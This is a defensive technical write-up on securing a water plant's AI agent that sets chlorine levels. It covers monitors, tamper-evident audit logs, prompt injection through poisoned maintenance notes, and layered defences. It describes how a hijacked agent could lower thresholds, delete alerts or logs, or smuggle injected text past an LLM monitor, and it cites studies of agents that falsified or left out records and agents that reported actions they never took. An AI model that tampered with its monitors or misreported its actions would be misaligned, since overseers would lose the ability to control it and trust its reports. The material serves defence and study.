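Behavioural monitoring doesn't work if the agent can change the monitor. If an agent can raise an alarm threshold, pause the monitoring or delete an alert, so can anyone who hijacks it. The agent might also do these things without an attacker, for instance if it has been instructed to keep the system running smoothly and treats the alarms as faults.

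NIST, NSA and CISA recommend limiting an agent's access to what its task requires, so an agent that chooses a chlorine setpoint should not be able to change the monitor. They also tell organisations to expect that agents will often find and exploit weaknesses and misconfigurations. One of their ten practices is to validate and secure the monitors.

The monitor should run on a separate computer, with accounts separate from those of the agent and its administrators. It should take its data from the tool servers, the gateway and the network taps, because the agent's report of what it did may be false. If the data stops arriving, the gateway should hold the agent's proposals until somebody finds out why.

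The baseline needs protection too. If the monitor keeps learning from recent sessions, an agent that changes its behaviour slowly enough can change what the monitor treats as normal. A person should approve each update to the baseline and compare the new version with an old, fixed copy.

An LLM used as a monitor may also be vulnerable to prompt injection. AlignmentCheck reduces this risk by excluding tool outputs from its input, so an injected line in a maintenance note cannot reach it directly. However, a hijacked agent could still copy that line into its next tool call, which AlignmentCheck does read.

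Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, reports that the October practices caution against relying solely on AI to monitor and restrain other AI. Chris Painter, president of the AI testing organisation METR, told Congress that leading AI companies rely almost entirely on AI for this in their test environments, because there is too much data for people to read. The water plant's agent runs only 24 short sessions a day, so an operator could read several every morning and would soon know what the agent normally does.

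## Whether audit logs can be trusted after an intrusion

After an intrusion, an operator who reads the agent's sessions every morning can no longer safely assume that the records are genuine, because an intruder who controls a computer can usually edit its logs. Cryptography can protect what the computer recorded before the intruder arrived, as long as somebody elsewhere holds a recent fingerprint of the log. Because it cannot ensure that later entries are true, investigators need a second record of that period from a machine the intruder did not control.

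The agent can also destroy evidence itself. ASD's ACSC gives the example of an agent that installs software patches and has broad write access to files. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and it does both because its permissions allow it. The agencies recommend giving agents no write access to logs and holding any request to delete records until a person approves it.

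### Tamper-resistant, tamper-evident and immutable

Vendors use several similar terms for log protection. A tamper-resistant log is hard to alter, perhaps because only one account can write to the file. A tamper-evident log may be easy to alter, but a later check will reveal the change. "Immutable" usually describes storage that prevents anyone from changing or deleting a record for a set period.

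A tamper-evident log can still be incomplete or false. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) examines the common claim that an operator's logs are "complete and tamper-proof". An auditor can check signatures and compare the log with other records, but Zhao concludes that no available evidence could establish that a log is tamper-proof.

### What a record of the agent must contain

At seven on a hot evening, a poisoned maintenance note leads the water plant's agent to lower the chlorine setpoint from 1.3 to 1.2 milligrams per litre. A useful record of that change would contain:

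| Field | Example | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Agent identity | The agent's own account and key | Was it the agent or the operator? |
| Versions | Model, standing instructions and tools | Had somebody changed the agent? |
| Inputs | Recent readings and note 212, with a hash of each | What could have influenced it? |
| Proposed action | Proposal 5102: chlorine setpoint, 1.2 | What did it ask for? |
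| Gateway decision | Accepted under version 12 of the limits | Which rules applied? |
| Approver | None required | Did a person agree to this value? |
| Command sent | Write 1.2 to the dosing PLC | What did the gateway do? |
| Measured effect | Setpoint read back as 1.2; later chlorine readings | What happened to the water? |
| Time | 19:00:03, from a clock shared by all the machines | In what order did things happen? |

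*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) proposes a similar record with eight fields, including one for delegation, when one agent asks another to act. The water plant has only one agent, so it can leave that field out.

The exact value matters, but an audit log may not record it. Zhao examined a September 2026 draft from the IETF, a body that writes internet standards, and found that the draft's minimum audit fields include the requested action but not details such as an email's recipient. An equivalent record at the plant would show that the agent changed the chlorine setpoint, but not the new value.

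The approver field may also be unreliable, because when an operator clicks "yes" in the agent's chat window, the only record of the click may come from the agent's own software. The IETF draft does not treat such a confirmation as authorisation in itself. Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend a signature or token that ties the approver to the specific action.

### Hash chains

A hash function turns any piece of data into a short value of fixed length, called a hash. Changing one character of the data produces a completely different hash, and nobody can feasibly find two pieces of data with the same one. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 32 bytes. A hash chain combines each log entry with the hash before it:

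h(i) = H(h(i−1), entry i)

SHA-256 is impractical to calculate by hand, so suppose H is a much weaker function. It multiplies the previous hash by 31, adds the setpoint in hundredths of a milligram per litre, and keeps the remainder after division by 997. The chain starts from 0.

| Time | Setpoint | Calculation | Stored hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18:00 | 1.3 | 31 × 0 + 130 = 130 | 130 |
| 19:00 | 1.2 | 31 × 130 + 120 = 4,150 | 162 |
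| 20:00 | 1.1 | 31 × 162 + 110 = 5,132 | 147 |

An intruder changes the second setpoint to 1.3 to make the decline seem to start an hour later. Anyone who checks the chain now calculates 31 × 130 + 130 = 4,160, which leaves a remainder of 172, but the stored hash is 162.

The intruder can replace 162 with 172, but this moves the mismatch to the third entry, where the calculation now gives 457 instead of 147. If the intruder replaces that hash too, every calculation matches again. Only someone who had kept a copy of the original 147 could detect the change.

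SHA-256 has the same weakness, because anyone can run the function. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes an authorisation system for agents, acknowledges that someone with enough privileges could rewrite the system's whole hash chain. The system therefore lets operators keep the latest hash in external, append-only storage.

The newest entry in a hash-chained log is the least protected because no later entry contains its hash. Bindschaedler and colleagues edited and deleted entries at ten positions in a synthetic log of 10,000 events. A hash chain alone detected nine of ten edits and nine of ten deletions, missing only the change to the final entry in each case.

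### Keys that change with every entry

A secret key makes a chain harder to rewrite, because each entry then carries a message authentication code (MAC) that an intruder without the key cannot forge. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) reports a test in which such a chain exposed all 500 attempts at tampering, including deleted entries and forged codes. The test assumed an attacker without the key, but an intruder who takes over the logging computer will probably find it there.

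In the 1990s, Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey proposed a way to stop an intruder from forging earlier log entries, which was to change the key that authenticates them after every entry. The logger starts with key K(0) and gives a copy to a trusted computer elsewhere. After writing entry i, it calculates the next key as K(i+1) = H(K(i)) and erases K(i). H is a one-way function, so an intruder who steals K(100) cannot work back to K(99) and forge an earlier entry. The cryptographers Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee called this property forward integrity.

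The intruder can still delete entries 90 to 99, but cannot write convincing replacements. The log then either jumps from 89 to 100, which is obvious, or stops at 89, which could look like a crash. The trusted computer should therefore require an entry every few minutes, even when nothing has happened.

Evolving keys require careful management, and a verifier has to work through the entries in order (*Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments*, 2026). A backup that contains an old key would undo the protection for every entry after that key. Anyone who holds K(0) can also forge the whole log, which makes the method less useful in a dispute between the waterworks and its regulator.

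### Merkle trees and outside witnesses

A Merkle tree lets someone check one entry without reading the rest of the log. The logger hashes each entry, then keeps hashing the results in pairs until one hash, the root, remains. With four entries A, B, C and D, the proof for B is the hash of A and the combined hash of C and D. A verifier combines these with the hash of B and compares the result with the root.

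Each extra level doubles the number of entries but adds only one hash to the proof. A tree with 20 levels holds 1,048,576 (2<sup>20</sup>) entries, and each proof needs 20 hashes of 32 bytes, or 640 bytes in total. The water plant would fill this tree in about two months if it logged a chlorine reading every five seconds. It could prove to the regulator that a single reading is in the log without handing over the others.

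Scott Crosby and Dan Wallach developed this approach for audit logs in 2009. According to *Right to History* (2026), their design needed a 3-kilobyte proof for a log of 80 million events. Certificate Transparency, which records website certificates in public logs, uses the same kind of tree. Its logs also produce consistency proofs, which show that a new version of a log only adds entries to the old one.

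A root is useful only if somebody beyond the intruder's reach has a copy. Without such a witness, an intruder can build a new tree as easily as a new chain. The witness needs only the root and the number of entries, not the log. The waterworks could email both to its regulator every hour.

Witnesses also prevent an operator from showing different logs to different people. Bindschaedler and colleagues created ten false versions of a log, each internally consistent. Checking each version alone found nothing wrong, but comparing them with roots stored outside exposed all ten.

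They stored the roots on a public blockchain, a ledger shared by many computers, at a projected cost of $2.30 per 100,000 events. They consider this worthwhile mainly when the parties have not agreed on a neutral witness. For internal audits, they think hash chains with write-once storage are enough. A waterworks and its regulator probably don't need a blockchain, because they can agree on a witness in advance.

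The less often the plant sends a root, the more an intruder can erase. The $2.30 figure is based on one root per 100 events. If the plant's agent produces ten events an hour, a batch of 100 takes ten hours to fill, which is far too long for a chlorine incident. The plant should send a root after every session, even if the batch isn't full.

### Write-once storage and one-way export

Write-once storage allows new records but prevents changes to old ones or their deletion. Some systems use media that a drive can physically write only once, and others enforce the rule in software. Software protection depends on who controls the settings, because an administrator may be able to shorten the retention period or close the whole account. The plant should therefore not give that role to anyone who administers the agent.

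The storage preserves false entries as well as true ones. An intruder could also fill it with useless records, so the plant needs to limit how much each machine can send.

One-way export keeps stored logs out of reach of an intruder on the control network. At the water plant, the command gateway would number each log entry and send it out through a data diode, as the historian does with its readings. An intruder who later takes over the gateway can send false entries but cannot alter those already stored.

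The receiving computer can't request a missing entry back through the diode. If entry 5,104 arrives straight after 5,102, it can raise an alarm, and staff can then look for 5,103 in the gateway's local copy. The copy on the receiving side is closer to the office network, so it needs its own protection and should be kept on write-once storage.

### What no cryptography repairs

If an intruder controls the program that writes the log, every false entry gets a valid hash. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Hearsay* with aider, a coding agent. They added a hash chain to its record and made its scaffolding write false entries in 28 runs, leaving out a reply from the model in half and adding an invented sentence in the other half. The chain passed every check in all 28 runs.

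Records can be incomplete even without an attacker. Dai and colleagues ran the coding agent SWE-agent unmodified. When the model called several tools at once, the scaffolding rejected the calls and recorded neither the calls nor the rejection. For this or one other reason, it left messages out of the saved records in 19 of 28 runs with one model, and nothing in those records showed that messages were missing.

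Zhao proves that no analysis of an agent's own log can establish whether the log omits a command. In the proof, the agent sends two permitted commands on one evening. On another, it sends the same two and a forbidden third, which it leaves out of its log. The two logs are identical, so any test that reads only the log must give the same result for both evenings.

Careful reading doesn't help much to detect tampering either. Dai and colleagues altered one item in each of 115 records and asked AI models whether anyone had tampered with them. One model flagged 49 per cent of the altered records and 5 per cent of the originals. Another flagged 85 per cent of the altered records, but also 42 per cent of the originals. The majority vote of human readers caught 37 per cent of the altered records.

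As a remedy, a separate program kept a second record of the processes that ran, the files that changed, and all traffic between the scaffolding and the model. Comparing the two records exposed all 28 falsified runs. In a stricter test, with the rules fixed beforehand, the comparison found 64 of 66 alterations. The check for invented or rewritten text flagged none of the 84 unaltered records.

Those tests used short coding tasks, but the principle suits a waterworks unusually well because a plant already has several independent records. Network taps, the historian and the second chlorine analyser all record effects of the agent's actions without relying on the agent. By contrast, Dai and colleagues examined 16 frameworks for building agents and found that none keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the framework.

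The end of a log is vulnerable too. If the regulator receives a root at 20:00 and an intruder takes over the logger at 20:40, the intruder can erase the entries from the 40 minutes in between. Sending roots more often shortens that period but doesn't eliminate it. If a root doesn't arrive, someone should call the plant.

The reason for an agent's action is the hardest part of the log to verify. An agent may write that it lowered the chlorine because the weather had cooled, when the real cause was a poisoned note. The log can prove that the model produced this explanation, but not that the explanation is correct. Joo and Kim's agents reported setpoint changes they had never made, which suggests that such statements may be weak evidence.

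Experts disagree about whether to keep records of an agent's internal reasoning. ASD's ACSC recommends monitoring it along with the agent's inputs and outputs. Bindschaedler and colleagues deliberately leave it out of the log because it varies between models, may contain private information, and contracts sometimes forbid logging it. The water plant could reasonably keep it for a few months as a source of leads, provided that investigators treat it as the agent's own account and confirm it with other evidence.

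### Reconstructing one evening

Suppose the decline in the first example continues. At 20:45 an alarm wakes the operator on call, who finds the setpoint at 0.6, disconnects the agent and restores 1.4. The plant still has its old PLC, with no authentication, and a tap copies all traffic on the PLC's network cable. The next morning an investigator lines up the records:

| Time | Agent's tool servers | Gateway log | Network tap | Historian |
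|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18:59 | Notes tool returns note 212 | No entry | No write | Setpoint 1.3 |
| 19:00 | Proposal for 1.2 | Accepted | Write of 1.2 | Setpoint 1.2 |
| 20:00 | Proposal for 1.1 | Accepted | Write of 1.1 | Setpoint 1.1 |
| 20:25 | No entry | No entry | Write of 0.6 from the gateway's address | Setpoint 0.6 |
| 20:50 | No entry | Agent disconnected | Write of 1.4 from the operator's screen | Setpoint 1.4 |

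She begins with the gateway log, recalculating its hashes and comparing the result with the root that the regulator received just after 20:00. The two match, so nobody has changed the earlier entries since then. Later entries might be false or missing.

Next she checked the clocks. The data historian's clock was four minutes slow, which made the chlorine seem to fall before the command that caused the drop. The write of 1.2 appears in every record, so she used it to correct the historian's times in the table.

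The first two changes are easy to trace because each has a proposal number that links the agent's request to the gateway's decision, and the tap shows the same value reaching the PLC. She follows the input field to note 212, which contains an instruction for the agent to lower the chlorine.

Storing log data in separate fields makes this kind of search much faster. In a simulated investigation by Bindschaedler and colleagues, a text search for the safety check on a harmful action returned 79 matches, only one of them relevant. A search of the right field returned just that one. The researchers wrote the questions themselves. They also compared the system with plain text logs, and the gap might have been smaller against a mature commercial tool.

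The note's presence does not prove that it caused the change, so the investigator runs the same model version in isolation on otherwise identical inputs, 20 times with the note and 20 times without it. She repeats the runs because the model's output varies. If the agent lowers the setpoint almost every time with the note and never without it, the note very probably caused the change.

The write at 20:25 has no matching proposal, and the gateway's hourly limit would have blocked a drop from 1.1 to 0.6. Either an intruder controls the gateway and kept the command out of its log, or another machine sent the command using the gateway's address, which the old PLC could not have detected.

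With Zhao's method, an auditor can separate what the records establish from what they leave open. The auditor states each claim precisely, decides beforehand which records would settle it, and then judges it supported, contradicted or undecidable. The claim that every command from the gateway's address stayed within the limits is contradicted, since one reliable exception is enough. The claim that the gateway itself sent the command is undecidable, but a second tap on the gateway's own cable would have settled it.

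If the investigator had stopped at the poisoned note, staff might have deleted it and reconnected the agent while an intruder was still on the control network. Instead, they keep the gateway offline and examine every machine that could have reached the PLC.

Staff can use the process records to identify which water may be affected. Water dosed at 19:00 would not have left the tank for the first household until 23:00, so when the operator acted at 20:50 there were still about two hours to close the outlet and test the tank. The second analyser also recorded the chlorine falling after 20:25, so it is unlikely that someone had only falsified the historian.

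### Old equipment, missing entries and measured costs

The investigator relied on the network tap because old controllers rarely log much. CISA says logging and forensic features in OT are often minimal, and advises operators to capture event logs, engineering files, database queries, and network and process data. Even if a PLC doesn't record who changed its setpoint, the change can still show up in the traffic on its cable and in the chlorine level.

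Newer systems lose records too. Jing found that 9.66 per cent of entries disappeared when two processes wrote to the same log at once, and 31.32 per cent disappeared with eight processes. The losses stopped when each process had to wait its turn and confirm that its entry had reached the disk. The software also skipped damaged lines without warning, so an investigator might not have known that anything was missing. The water plant can reduce the risk of losing entries by giving the gateway, jump host and tool servers separate logs.

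The cryptography itself costs very little. *AuditWeave* (2026), which describes a logging library for AI-assisted work, reports a large relative slowdown but a small absolute one, and other recent measurements point the same way:

| Source | Measured cost |
|---|---|
| Bindschaedler and colleagues | A median of 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event, against 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for plain logging |
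| *AuditWeave* | 93 times the cost of adding to a plain list, but still about 44,600 events per second on one processor core |
| *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* | More than 130,000 entries per second, with under 5 megabytes of memory for 100,000 records |
| Jing | About 4.5 times the delay per write, to stop simultaneous writers losing entries |
| Dai and colleagues | An outside record 2.78 times the size of the records it checked |

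Bindschaedler and colleagues also measured occasional delays of about 30 milliseconds when their system closed a batch and signed its root. These delays could disturb a fast control loop if it ran on the same processor as the logging system, but they hardly matter to an agent that acts once an hour.

Searching a log can be slower than writing to it. In Jing's system, finding the oldest entry in a log of 50,000 lines took 676 milliseconds, which improvements reduced to 228. A gateway that searches its whole log for an old approval before each command would slow down as the log grows.

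The storage needed depends mostly on how much text the plant keeps. At ten events an hour and 512 bytes each, a year of basic records takes about 45 megabytes. If the agent calls its model four times a session with 50 kilobytes of text each time, the full inputs add about 1.8 gigabytes. This is manageable for one agent, but for larger systems, ASD's ACSC warns that long and repetitive logs can make useful information hard to find.

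The logs also contain personal information, such as who approved a setpoint and when, or which technician wrote a note. A privacy law may require the plant to erase some of it, which seems to conflict with a log that nobody can change. *aiAuthZ* resolves this by encrypting the sensitive text and putting only its hash in the chain. The operator can later erase the encrypted text, and the chain still passes its checks.

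Other designs destroy the encryption keys instead, which needs more care. In Bindschaedler and colleagues' system, a single batch key generates the keys for all the events in a batch. Deleting one event's key achieves nothing while the batch key exists, because anyone with the batch key can regenerate the event's key. The researchers do not claim that destroying keys would satisfy European data protection law in every case.

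### Legal duties to keep logs

The most specific rule is Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act, which requires high-risk AI systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. The article covers events that help identify risks, detect substantial modifications and monitor the system in use (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 12*), but it does not require hash chains, outside witnesses or any other form of tamper evidence.

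The rule does not apply yet, because an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed it (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, it will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, which include safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. It will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products covered by other EU safety laws.

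A European version of the water plant's agent might fall outside the rule. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, an infrastructure system is high-risk under the European Commission's draft guidelines only if it meets all of several conditions. The Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a set of examples linked to those guidelines, includes an AI pressure sensor for drinking water but excludes a gas pipeline maintenance tool that does not control safety functions, where separate safety systems keep working.

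On that basis, an agent that only recommends setpoints is probably not high-risk. An agent that writes them is harder to classify, because the plant's safety relay does not protect against too little chlorine. If no other independent safeguard does, a regulator could reasonably treat the agent as a safety component.

Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* shows that providers of high-risk systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise. The software vendor Flux Point Studios reports the same minimum for organisations that use these systems. Zhao reports that in September 2026 an international technical standard on AI logging was at the final-draft stage and a European one was awaiting approval.

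Outside the EU, duties vary by country and industry. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that regulators may require a robust audit trail of AI-driven decisions, which can be hard to produce.

Six months of logs is short for an investigation, because an attacker can plant a false memory in an agent long before it has any effect, and the intruders at the Massachusetts utility stayed for about nine months. The water plant's basic records are small enough to keep for several years, so the plant could delete the bulky model inputs earlier and still trace which note the agent read and when.

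## Whether the layers fail together

Several imperfect layers together provide strong protection only if the attacks that get past one layer are mostly different from those that get past the others.

### Four layers with one weakness

Suppose an attack must pass four protective layers, and each misses 10 per cent of attacks. If the misses are independent, the share that gets through is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001, or 0.01 per cent.

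Now suppose that in 5 per cent of attacks the intruder has a stolen password that defeats all four layers. Each layer still misses 10 per cent of attacks overall, so it misses about 5.3 per cent of the remaining ones. All four layers miss the same remaining attack in only about 0.0007 per cent of all attacks. About 5 per cent of attacks therefore get through, 500 times as many as when the layers fail independently.

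An engineer who tested each layer separately would measure a miss rate of 10 per cent whether or not the layers shared a weakness. With the shared weakness, four layers together miss 5 per cent of attacks, only half as many as one layer alone. A fifth layer that accepts the same password would stop almost none of the remaining attacks, but an independent one would cut the total to 2.5 per cent even if it missed half of all attacks.

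Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, apply results from software reliability to this problem. For two detectors, A and B, with average miss rates Q(A) and Q(B):

P(both miss) = Q(A) × Q(B) + covariance

The covariance is positive if the detectors tend to miss the same attacks, zero if their misses are unrelated, and negative if each tends to catch what the other misses. Suppose half the attacks on the water plant are forged commands and half are poisoned notes, and the plant can choose among three monitors. If misses are independent within each type of attack, the results are:

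| | Forged commands | Poisoned notes | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor A misses | 2% | 18% | 10% |
| Monitor B misses | 2% | 18% | 10% |
| Monitor C misses | 18% | 2% | 10% |
| A and B both miss | 0.04% | 3.24% | 1.64% |
| A and C both miss | 0.36% | 0.36% | 0.36% |

Multiplying the averages would give a miss rate of 1 per cent for either pair. A and C do better because they have opposite weaknesses, which Littlewood and Strigini call "tailored diversity". Even if the independence assumption is wrong, A and C together can't miss more than 2 per cent, because for each type, one of them catches 98 per cent.

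Running two monitors on separate computers, or buying them from different makers, also helps, but it does not guarantee that their weaknesses differ. In experiments on programs written separately for the same task, the programs often failed on the same inputs. Pairs were still much more reliable than single programs, but far less reliable than they would have been if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini consider claims of independent failure "hard to justify and rarely (if ever) correct".

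### How process engineers count layers

Process engineers have a standard method, layer of protection analysis (LOPA), for deciding whether a plant has enough safeguards. They estimate how often something will go wrong, multiply that by the probability that each safeguard fails, and compare the result with a target.

*Cyber LOPA* (Tantawy, Abdelwahed and Erradi, 2020) works through the example of a chemical reactor that might overflow. It assumes that the control system fails once in ten years, operators fail to step in one time in ten, and the containment wall fails one time in 100. Together these give one serious overflow in 10,000 years. The target is one in a million years, so the reactor needs a safety system that fails no more than about one time in 100. Including the other causes of an overflow changes that figure to one in 113.

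Multiplying the layers' failure probabilities requires the layers to be independent, so standard LOPA gives no credit for a layer that depends on another. *Dependent, independent, and pseudo-independent protection layers in risk analysis* points out that this overstates the risk when a layer is only partly dependent, while assuming full independence may understate it.

Engineers often overlook dependence. After the 2005 explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot in England, regulators reviewed LOPA studies from similar sites. Chambers and Pearson (2011), in *A Discussion of Some Common Pitfalls*, report that the studies handled dependence inconsistently. They warn, for instance, that a supposedly independent high-level alarm may rely on the same operator who is already watching the tank fill, or on the same shut-off valve. The water plant has a similar problem if the same on-call operator approves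 unusual setpoints, answers the alarms and tests the water.

Cyber attacks are a further reason the layers can fail together when a data link connects the safety system to the control system. Duplicating a valve doesn't help if an intruder can order both valves to stay open. Tantawy and colleagues add two probabilities to the reactor example: a 0.3 per cent chance that a direct attack on the safety system succeeds, and a 4.26 per cent chance that an intruder in the control system can cross the link. To meet the target, the safety hardware may then fail at most one time in 500, instead of one in 113. If a direct attack succeeds more than about 0.67 per cent of the time, no hardware is reliable enough to meet the target.

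These attack probabilities are illustrative, and the result is sensitive to them. Near the limit, raising the chance of a direct attack by 0.1 percentage points changes the required reliability by around 80 per cent.

### An attacker who adapts

The failure rates in ordinary LOPA come from field experience, and they stay fairly stable because a bearing wears out regardless of which safeguard is weakest. An attacker, however, looks for the weakest safeguard. In the example with three monitors, an attacker who sends only poisoned notes raises the share that A and B both miss from 1.64 to 3.24 per cent. The share that A and C both miss stays at 0.36 per cent, at least until the attacker invents a type of attack that neither handles well.

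An attacker can also keep trying. If each attempt has a 0.01 per cent chance of success and the attempts differ enough to be treated as independent, the attacker needs about 7,000 attempts for an even chance of succeeding at least once, compared with 14 if each has a 5 per cent chance. AI makes each attempt less work, so a plant needs to disconnect a persistent attacker as well as block individual attacks.

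Littlewood and Strigini still defend the use of probabilities, because the owner of a system doesn't know what an attacker will try next and because a rough model can show that one design is better than another across a wide range of assumptions. That seems right for choosing between two designs, but a rough model is a poor basis for promising a regulator that only one attack in 10,000 will succeed.

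### Triton

In 2017 intruders got through successive layers of security at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. According to the FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022), they moved from the office network to the control network and then to the safety controllers, where they installed malware called Triton. Triton gave them complete remote control of the safety system. The US government attributes the malware to a Russian state research institute.

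Several safeguards had weaknesses. E&E News reports that a poorly configured firewall let the intruders into the office network. Automation World's *Cyber Attack Hits Safety System in Critical Infrastructure* reports that the security company Dragos found the plant had connected its safety system to the operations network, against best practice. Someone had also left a controller's key switch in "program" mode, the setting for changing its software. SANS notes that plants have increasingly let safety systems share networks, workstations and instruments with ordinary controls.

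These were separate mistakes, but the network connections let one group of intruders exploit them in turn. The plant escaped serious damage partly by luck, because bugs in the malware caused several safety controllers to detect an anomaly, and the plant automatically went into a safe state. Purdue cyberTAP's *The Triton Malware Attack* says the plant had shut down once before, and the owners called in investigators only after the second shutdown. The intruders later broke into a file server to learn how the plant had responded.

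The FBI recommends isolated safety networks, locked cabinets, regular checks of the keys and an alarm whenever a controller is in program mode. Removing the key costs almost nothing, and an intruder can't turn the key remotely. The water plant's safety relay is even simpler because it has no software to rewrite.

### Shared causes in an agent system

At the water plant, any of the following could defeat several layers at once:

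| Shared cause | What could go wrong | How to separate it |
|---|---|---|
| One identity service | An intruder who controls it can log in to the jump host, gateway and monitor | Keep office and OT identity systems unconnected; have the gateway and monitor check their own administrators |
| One administrator account | An intruder can change firewall rules, gateway limits, alarm thresholds and log settings | Use a different account for each layer, and give the agent's administrator no control over the monitor or logs |
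| One software supplier | A corrupt update disables the gateway and the monitor on the same day | Use different suppliers and update one layer at a time |
| One time source | Expired proposals look current, and log entries appear in the wrong order | Compare two clocks and raise an alarm if they differ; reject old proposal numbers whatever the time |
| One AI model as agent and monitor | The same text misleads both | Check the setpoint with fixed rules, and use a different model that doesn't read the notes |
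| One chlorine analyser | The PLC, agent and monitor all receive the same false reading | Add a second analyser and test the water by hand |
| One operator on call | Nobody answers the alarm or tests the water | Call a second person after ten minutes |

Updating one layer at a time limits the damage from a corrupt update but leaves known flaws open for longer. CISA advises patching remote access systems and devices at the network's edge more often than other OT equipment, so the plant should probably update those first and wait a week before updating the rest. Buying layers from different suppliers may not stop them failing together, because the suppliers may use the same software component without the plant's knowledge.

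Using a different AI model as the monitor helps less than it might seem. *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes a failure to separate instructions from data as one of six basic mechanisms that make LLM agents vulnerable across different tasks and designs. A second model from another company may therefore follow the same poisoned note. A rule that rejects setpoints below 0.5 checks only a number, so it can't follow instructions in the note.

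### One poisoned note in the complete design

Suppose the plant has built every layer, including a trip that closes the treated-water tank's outlet valve if the second analyser reads below 0.7 milligrams per litre in summer. On a hot evening the setpoint is 1.3, and the seasonal table recommends 1.4. The gateway allows changes of 0.1 an hour and keeps the setpoint within 0.3 of the operator's last confirmed value, 1.2. From seven o'clock, a maintenance note makes the agent lower the setpoint by 0.1 every hour.

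| Layer | What it stops | What passes | What it records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network zones | Direct connections from the agent's server to the PLC | The note and the proposals, which use permitted paths | Ordinary connections |
| Credentials and signatures | Nothing, because the proposals are genuine | All the proposals | The agent's account and each proposal number |
| Command gateway | Any setpoint below 0.9 | 1.2, 1.1, 1.0 and 0.9 | Each decision and the value read back from the PLC |
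| Behavioural monitoring | Later proposals, which the gateway holds after an alarm at 22:00 | The first four changes | The growing gap between the proposals and the seasonal table |
| Tamper-evident log | Nothing | All the changes | The note and the changes, with fingerprints at the regulator |
| Low-chlorine trip | Nothing, because chlorine stays above 0.7 | Water dosed at 0.9 or more | Readings from the second analyser |

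The operator wakes at ten, restores the setpoint to 1.4 and tests the water. The first water dosed at 1.2 won't leave the tank for another hour. If she sleeps through the alarm, the setpoint stays at 0.9 until morning, so the limits the engineers chose need to be safe for a whole night.

Only the gateway and the monitor limit the damage before the trip. If each independently missed 10 per cent of poisoned notes, 1 per cent would get past both, compared with 0.01 per cent for four such layers.

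Now suppose the plant's only IT contractor uses a single account to administer the firewalls, jump host, gateway, monitor and log server. An intruder steals the password and logs in at half past six. The note now tells the agent to propose 0.5, the lowest setpoint that the PLC's own program accepts.

| Layer | What it stops | What passes | What it records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network zones | Nothing, because the intruder has opened a path from the office network | The intruder's connections and the proposal | The rule change, unless the intruder deletes it |
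| Credentials and signatures | Nothing, because both logins are valid | The intruder's login and the agent's proposal | Changes under the contractor's name |
| Command gateway | Nothing, because the intruder has removed the hourly and cumulative limits | A drop from 1.3 to 0.5 at 19:00 | A new version of the limits, unless the intruder hides it |
| Behavioural monitoring | Nothing, because the intruder has raised the alarm threshold | The same drop | No alarm |
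| Tamper-evident log | Nothing | The same drop | Reliable entries up to the last fingerprint, at 18:00; later ones may be false |
| Low-chlorine trip | Water leaving the tank, once the second analyser reads below 0.7 | Weakly dosed water into the tank | The closed valve, which staff can see |

The trip still protects the town because the contractor's account can't reach it. The account can't reach the regulator's fingerprint of the log either, so investigators can trust the log up to six o'clock. But the intruder has interrupted the supply, and the town depends on the clean water stored beyond the valve.

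If each layer had used a separate account, an attacker with the same stolen password might have been able to open a firewall but not to change the gateway's limits or disable the monitor's alarm.

### Testing the layers in combination

These traces contain only reasoning about a fictional plant. To measure what each layer contributes, researchers would attack the complete design, then remove one layer at a time and repeat the attacks.

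Neither Jing's tests of a command gate nor Booz Allen's published results show how an industrial plant would fare with any one layer removed. Jing's tests come fairly close, but they added layers instead of removing them. In those tests, the sandbox stopped three quarters of the disguised attacks that the division of roles had let through.

Removing layers one at a time could also mislead. If the gateway and the monitor would each stop the same attack, removing either one makes no difference, and both look useless. Four layers give 16 combinations, including all and none, and testing every combination would show which layers can make up for the loss of others. The attackers should be free to change their methods for each combination.

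The tests should also include slow attacks. Chu's survey sorts attacks and defences into 28 combinations of agent component and timescale. It found no published defence for seven of them, three of which have documented attacks. Extra layers may do little against these attacks if no layer addresses them.

### What a small utility should build first

Each new layer costs money and takes staff time. Littlewood and Strigini note that an extra detector also adds false alarms and load on the system. CISA warns that monitoring tools for every part of a network may cost too much, and suggests covering the largest or most important parts. It also maintains Malcolm, a free network monitoring tool that can read common OT protocols, but a waterworks still needs somebody to read the alerts.

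Complexity can also create the shared weaknesses that layers are supposed to avoid. A contractor who visits once a week to look after six security products may well use the same password for all of them. Such a utility is probably safer with three layers that it can keep separate. A sensible order would be:

1. Install independent safety trips, and practise running the plant without the agent. Trips work against attacks, mistakes and ordinary equipment faults, and they protect the town even if every later item on this list fails.
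2. List every device, take controllers off the public internet and replace default passwords. This is cheap, and it closes the routes that attackers have recently used against US water systems.
3. Divide the network into zones, with a jump host for remote access and separate administrator accounts. CISA calls segmentation one of the most foundational and effective controls in OT, and it strongly recommends a jump host.
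4. Send process data and logs out through a one-way link. One link can serve both an advisory agent and any later investigation.
5. Monitor the boundary between the office and control networks, where CISA says the risk is often greatest. One well-placed monitor is easier to maintain than a dozen.
6. Add a command gateway only if the agent needs to change setpoints. An advisory agent doesn't need one, so a small utility can save the cost until it has evidence that faster changes would be worth it.
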